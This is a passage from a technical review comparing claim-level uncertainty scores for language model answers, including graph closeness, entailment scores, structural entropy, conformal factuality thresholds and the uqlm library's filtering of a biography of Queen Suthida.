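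The scaling of closeness could also affect how well the scores rank claims from many prompts together. In Jiang and colleagues' version, claims tend to score higher overall when the responses to their prompt agree. Bouchard and colleagues' rescaling removes part of that signal.

The studies also judged entailment differently. Bouchard and colleagues used DeBERTa, a fairly small inference model, while Jiang and colleagues prompted a large language model. In *SeSE*'s test, DeBERTa did poorly at linking long responses to short claims, and GPT-5-mini did much better. Wrong links could hurt closeness more than a plain average, because each one changes the distances between many other nodes.

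Finally, the studies labeled claims by different rules. In the later study, a claim counted as false if it contained any information missing from the Wikipedia article, even if it was true, whereas Jiang and colleagues dropped such claims. The later study used Gemini 2.5 Flash for grading, and when GPT-4o regraded a sample, the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims. That is good agreement, but disagreement on about one label in ten is a lot when the scores differ by less than 0.01.

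### Calibration and cost

Jiang and colleagues didn't measure calibration because they wanted scores for removing false claims, and a ranking is enough for that. The later results suggest that readers shouldn't treat any of these scores as a probability. PageRank has a very high calibration error because its values add up to 1 over the whole graph. Each claim therefore gets a score near zero, which makes the error roughly equal to the share of true claims but doesn't affect the ranking.

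Closeness and the entailment score look reasonable by comparison, but on the science and geography prompts, neither had a better Brier score than giving every claim the model's overall accuracy as its score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a score and the outcome, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The constant score would produce a Brier score of 0.19 to 0.22, while the entailment score got 0.22 to 0.24 and closeness got 0.19 to 0.24.

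Bouchard and colleagues tuned a threshold on Llama 4's responses to one dataset and applied it to the other. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall for true claims, fell by no more than 0.03, and they concluded that thresholds transfer well. On the science and geography prompts, however, even a threshold tuned on the same dataset gave an F1 of only 0.84 for both scores, compared with about 0.85 for calling every claim true.

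The entailment score requires less compute than a graph. With $m$ sampled responses, it takes $m+1$ generations beyond the original response, while a graph takes about $3m+1$. The graph also required about 750 entailment checks per prompt, which took 7.5 hours per dataset on one graphics processor, compared with 250 checks and 2.5 hours for the entailment score.

A smaller graph doesn't make up the difference in computation. In Jiang and colleagues' results, closeness with five responses beat self-consistency with ten in all six comparisons, on both measures. But closeness with five responses needs four samples and 13 further generations, while self-consistency with ten needs nine samples and only 10 further generations. Anyone who wants to use claims from every response has to split and merge the samples anyway, and closeness then adds almost no computation.

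Bouchard and colleagues recommend the entailment score as the default, with as few as five samples. Going from one sample to three raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. They didn't repeat this experiment for the graph scores because merging took too much computation.

### Structural entropy

To calculate structural entropy, *SeSE* arranges the claim-response graph in a tree, with the whole graph at the root, single nodes as leaves and groups of closely linked nodes in between. It keeps merging and combining groups as long as this lowers the total entropy and the tree stays within a set height. A claim's score is the sum of one term for each group $\alpha$ on the path from the root down to the claim:

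$$\text{SeSE}(c) = -\sum_{\alpha} \frac{g_\alpha}{\text{vol}(G)} \log_2 \frac{\mathcal{V}_\alpha}{\mathcal{V}_{\alpha^-}}$$

Here $g_\alpha$ is the number of edges that cross the group's boundary, $\mathcal{V}_\alpha$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees, $\alpha^-$ is the group one level up, and $\text{vol}(G)$ is the sum of all degrees. A high score is meant to indicate that a claim is poorly connected and probably false.

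The printed formula seems to assign higher uncertainty to better-supported claims. In a tree with one level, a claim with $k$ edges scores $(k/\text{vol}(G)) \log_2(\text{vol}(G)/k)$, which rises with $k$ unless the claim accounts for over a third of the total degree. In the six-claim example, claim a, which all four responses support, scores 0.43, while each claim found in only one response scores 0.19. Deeper trees contain a term of the same form. The published results are far better than chance, so the code presumably uses a different sign or definition.

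Those results cover 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. 28% of DeepSeek-V3.1's claims were false, as were 25% of Gemini-3-Flash's. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 labelled the claims, and people decided where they disagreed. Some labels are debatable. For example, the claim that Danny Faure, a former president of Seychelles, focused on social development in office was labelled false for lack of direct evidence. The table gives AUROC.

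| Score | DeepSeek, FActScore | DeepSeek, PopQA | Gemini, FActScore | Gemini, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 0.646 |
| P(True) | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.766 | 0.789 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| *SeSE* | 0.811 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.859 |

Discrete semantic entropy turns each claim into questions, asks the model to answer them again and measures how much the answers vary. It came second here, although Bouchard and colleagues found that question-based scores for single claims reached an AUROC of about 0.65 at best. They attribute this to very small claims, which produce poor questions. If the claim is that a comedian was also an actor, a question about her profession has several correct answers, so variation among them doesn't indicate an error.

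The self-consistency results are harder to accept. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on the same two sources of entities, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85 and beat P(True) in every setting. In *SeSE*, its AUROC is 0.61 to 0.65, well below that of P(True). The models and claims differ, but a drop of this size suggests that the baseline was not simply a count of edges in the graph *SeSE* used.

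*SeSE* beat closeness and three other centralities, but it shows this comparison only in a bar chart without printed values. The chart omits degree centrality, which would have been the most useful comparison because it uses the same edges and would show how much the tree adds beyond counting them.

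## Using the scores to rewrite a response

Readers can use claim scores to spot doubtful facts, but Jiang and colleagues also use them to edit the answer, a procedure they call uncertainty-aware decoding. The name is a little misleading, because decoding normally means how a model picks each next token. This procedure only edits text the model has already written, so it remains a black-box method.

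The procedure takes the merged list of claims, drops every claim whose closeness score is below a threshold, and gives the rest to a language model to write up as a paragraph. In the six-claim example, a threshold of 0.4 keeps a, b and c and drops the three claims that only one response supports. Under the rewriting prompt, the model should use all the facts where possible, choose the most comprehensive version of any redundant ones, and let the number of facts determine the length.

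A higher threshold should give a shorter and more accurate paragraph. Jiang and colleagues measure this trade-off using factuality, the share of claims that are true, and informativeness, the number of true claims.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A user can pick the threshold by hand or fit it to labelled data. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to fit it so that, with a chosen probability, the filtered answer contains no false claims. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns results on a labelled calibration set into a guarantee for new cases, whatever model produced them.

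The method first gives each calibration prompt a number, $r$, which is the lowest safe threshold for that prompt. A threshold is safe if it and every higher threshold leave only true claims. Suppose a biography has true claims scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and false ones scoring 0.6 and 0.3. Any threshold above 0.6 is safe, so $r$ is 0.6, the score of the highest-ranked false claim. Removing that claim also removes the true claim at 0.5.

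With $n$ calibration prompts and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the method sorts the values of $r$ and uses the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold for new prompts. With 99 calibration prompts and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest value.

The proof assumes that the new prompt comes from the same source as the other 99. Its own $r$ is then equally likely to land at any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, where the chosen threshold is safe for it. The argument works for any claim score, good or bad, as long as no two values of $r$ tie. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties by adding a little random noise.

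A bad score shortens the answer without making it less reliable. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also notes that a valid guarantee doesn't determine how many claims are kept. Repeated errors are especially harmful because, if more than a tenth of prompts have a false claim that every response supports, a self-consistency filter can reach 90% reliability only by deleting nearly everything.

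Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored each claim by how many of five alternative answers supported it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, filtering raised the share of answers free of false claims by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims.

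### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and new prompts carries no information. Real use often breaks this condition. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons, including that users adapt to earlier responses and model updates change the answers. A threshold fitted on biographies also has no guarantee for questions about chemistry.

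The 90% is also an average over prompts. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* applied Mohri and Hashimoto's filter and found that answers about subjects likely to be under-represented were correct substantially less often. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), no method can give an exact guarantee for each prompt from finite data without strong assumptions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference* enforces a weaker guarantee, separately for each of several groups of prompts.

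The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a developer usually has one set and keeps reusing its threshold. If the prompts are independent, the true success rate of a threshold fitted on 99 of them has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 prompts at a time and saw a standard deviation of about 9 points, though some of that probably comes from their equally small test sets.

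### Does Graph Uncertainty keep it?

Jiang and colleagues set their threshold at a percentile "over training data claims" and, citing Mohri and Hashimoto, say that this provides a correctness guarantee. The procedure as described doesn't provide one, because a percentile over all claims fixes the share of claims that the filter removes. It doesn't use the labels, so the threshold would be the same whether 10% or 60% of the training claims were false.

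Taking the percentile over false claims only would use the labels, but it would control how often individual false claims are kept, not how often an answer still contains one. If the threshold were above the scores of 90% of false claims, a biography with five false claims would lose all five only 59% of the time, assuming their scores were independent ($0.9^5 = 0.59$). Mohri and Hashimoto take the quantile over prompts because their guarantee covers the whole answer.

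This looks easy to fix. For each training prompt, a developer could record the closeness of the highest-scoring false claim in the merged list, then take the quantile of those values. The same proof would hold with the merged list in place of a single response. The developer would need labels for every claim on the list, and the threshold would probably be higher, because a longer list is more likely to contain a high-scoring false claim.

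The rewriting step is harder to fix. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the final text is true exactly when all the claims that went into it are true, so the model must not add or drop anything. In their prompt for biographies, they tell the model to use only the facts provided. Jiang and colleagues tell it not to misrepresent facts or add filler, but they don't restrict it to the facts provided. The model may not follow even a strict prompt, and a linking word such as "therefore" can add a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the claims beside the paragraph so that users can check it.

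None of this undermines Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which varies the threshold and measures what comes out.

### The rewriting experiment

The experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo for every step, with 180 entities from FActScore and five responses for each. Two baselines involved no claim scores. One was greedy decoding, the single response at temperature 0. The other was Chain-of-Verification, in which the model plans checks on its own draft and revises it. The remaining methods all filtered claims:

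| Source of claims | Score used for filtering |
|---|---|
| Greedy response only | Self-consistency |
| Five responses | Self-consistency |
| Five responses | Self-consistency plus in-line verbalized confidence |
| Five responses | Closeness |

The first row is essentially Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, without the conformal threshold.

Every filtering method gave a better trade-off than greedy decoding or Chain-of-Verification. At the same number of claims as greedy decoding, filtering raised factuality by up to 18%. Closeness then added 2–4% over the best baseline, and at 95% precision it produced 70% more true claims. (Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the factuality gains are relative or in percentage points.)

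Filtering a single response can only shorten it, so an answer with as many claims as the greedy response but higher factuality has to include claims from other samples. The first two rows of the table use the same score, so comparing them separates the effect of the larger pool of claims from that of the better score. The larger pool helped when the user wanted more claims, but the highest factuality it could reach was lower than with the greedy response's claims alone. Someone who wants a few very safe facts may therefore do better with the smaller pool.

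The second and fourth rows differ only in the score used. Closeness gave the better trade-off and offered more thresholds to choose from. With five responses, self-consistency gives the same score to every claim that all five support, so any further cut within that group is random.

Closeness also gives those claims equal scores within one graph, but the score differs between graphs. A claim that all five responses support has a closeness of 0.56 in a graph with 20 claims but 0.52 in a graph with 60. A threshold of 0.54 would therefore delete every claim in the larger graph, even those that all five responses support. Abstaining in this way may be sensible when the responses had little in common.

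Empty answers can raise a method's average factuality, because Jiang and colleagues give an output with no claims, such as "I don't know", a factuality of 1 and an informativeness of 0. If a fifth of the answers are empty and the others are 90% true, average factuality is 92%. Those two extra points are as large as the lower end of the reported gain from closeness. The comparison still has some value because empty answers lower a method's informativeness. But Jiang and colleagues don't report the number of empty answers under each score, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from better sorting of claims.

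### Quality for a given amount of computation

Jiang and colleagues also compared quality at different compute budgets, measured as multiples of the computation that greedy decoding uses. They tuned the settings of their own method and of the self-consistency filter on greedy claims, and plotted the best result at each budget. Their method has a higher minimum budget because it has to build a graph. They report that above this minimum it is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither baseline matched its quality with less computation.

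The comparison included only greedy decoding and the filter on greedy claims. Jiang and colleagues left out baselines that use similar compute, reasoning that closeness had already beaten them in the main experiment. That is reasonable for self-consistency on the same pool, since both scores need the same graph. But a graded entailment score did as well as closeness in Bouchard and colleagues' ranking tests, and the comparison doesn't show whether it would be a better use of the same compute.

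One of the three quality measures, the product of factuality and informativeness, tends to give long answers higher scores. An answer with 80% factuality and 20 true claims scores 16, while one with 95% factuality and 15 true claims scores 14.25. A user who cares mainly about avoiding errors would prefer the second answer.

### Filtering newer models' answers

Bouchard and colleagues tested filtering on all five of their models and both datasets, with thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of claim scores. Accuracy rose in every combination. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of true ones from 0.72 to about 0.90. The entailment score generally gave the largest gains. The best graph score gave slightly smaller gains, and question-based scores gave much smaller ones. These figures cover only the claims that survive the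 filter, so they exclude any errors a model might introduce when it rewrites them.

By the same figures, the filter removed more true claims than false ones. Out of 100 claims, about 72 were true. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were true, so it removed about 27 true claims and 23 false ones.

A threshold also has to work on prompts that the developer hasn't labelled. In Bouchard and colleagues' transfer test, F1 dropped by at most 0.03, but even a small drop can matter because F1 is high without any filtering when most claims are true. On Llama 4's biographies, keeping every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81. A threshold tuned on other biographies gave 0.84 for the entailment score and 0.85 for closeness. With thresholds taken from the science and geography prompts, these fell to 0.81 and 0.83. The entailment score thus lost its whole advantage over no filter, and closeness lost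 more than half of its advantage.

Thresholds transfer worse between scores. When Bouchard and colleagues applied the threshold set for closeness to the entailment score, F1 dropped to 0.76 on both datasets, lower than the F1 from keeping every claim. Changing the score therefore requires setting a new threshold.

### Queen Suthida's birthday

Bouchard and colleagues released their methods in uqlm, an open-source Python library. Its documentation, CVS Health's *Graph-Based Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)*, includes an example using a short biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The example samples five responses in addition to the original and filters claims by their average entailment probability, the softer version of degree centrality. By default, the library drops claims that score below 1/3.

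The merged list has 37 claims, 14 of them from the original response. The filter keeps all 14 and removes 16 of the 23 claims that appear only in the other samples. The list below gives some of the results.

| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She worked as a flight attendant | 0.990 | kept |
| Her marriage took place in 2019 | 0.978 | kept |
| She married the king on May 1, 2019 | 0.331 | removed |
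| She was born in 1978 | 0.166 | removed |
| She secretly married the king | 0.165 | removed |

Suthida was born on 3 June 1978, so the filter deleted a correct fact. Its score of 0.166 is almost exactly 1/6, which indicates that one of the six responses gave the year. The claim about a secret marriage has nearly the same score, so the graded count does not distinguish a biographical fact that five responses left out from a questionable detail that one response added.

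The wedding date is also correct, but it was removed because its score fell just below the default threshold. Support from two of the six responses would give exactly 1/3, which is enough to keep a claim, but the inference model never assigns complete certainty, so the average was 0.331. The less specific claim that she married in 2019 stayed. A default of 0.3 would have kept the full date, along with a claim that she joined the army in 2010, which also scored 0.331.

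Losing facts like these is predictable. A model limited to 100 words, as it was here, has to leave out most of what it knows, and different samples leave out different things. Merging claims from several responses is meant to recover such details, but the filter then removes most of them because so few responses mention them. Across the biographies graded in the documentation, the default threshold raised the share of true claims from 63% to 74%, so about a quarter of the remaining claims were still false by the grader's standard.

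CVS Health also displays a rewritten biography of Suthida from a different run, in which the original response includes her date of birth and the rewritten one keeps it. However, this example shows that rewriting can introduce new claims. The new paragraph ends by crediting her military career with "ultimately leading to her role as queen", a causal claim that the original response doesn't make. The model seems to have added it while joining the facts together after filtering, so it was never scored.

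### Doubts that the reader no longer sees

Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered answers are more accurate but also sound more confident, which could lead people to rely on them too much. A hesitant or uneven answer gives readers a reason to check it. After filtering, the errors that remain are the ones with the most support among the samples, and they appear in a smooth paragraph that doesn't show that anything was removed.

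Filtering a response can hide that the question was ambiguous, even if every remaining fact is true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4's response to a question about John Estes listed four people of that name and stated that more information was needed to identify the right one. The filtered version describes only Sleepy John Estes, the blues musician.

Along with the rewritten response, uqlm returns the original, the score of every claim, whether the filter kept each claim, and an overall confidence for the answer before and after filtering. A developer can use this record to find the missing birth year or to try a different threshold, but it helps readers only if the application shows it to them. The application could also leave doubtful claims in the text and mark them, so readers would still see the birth year and know to check it.
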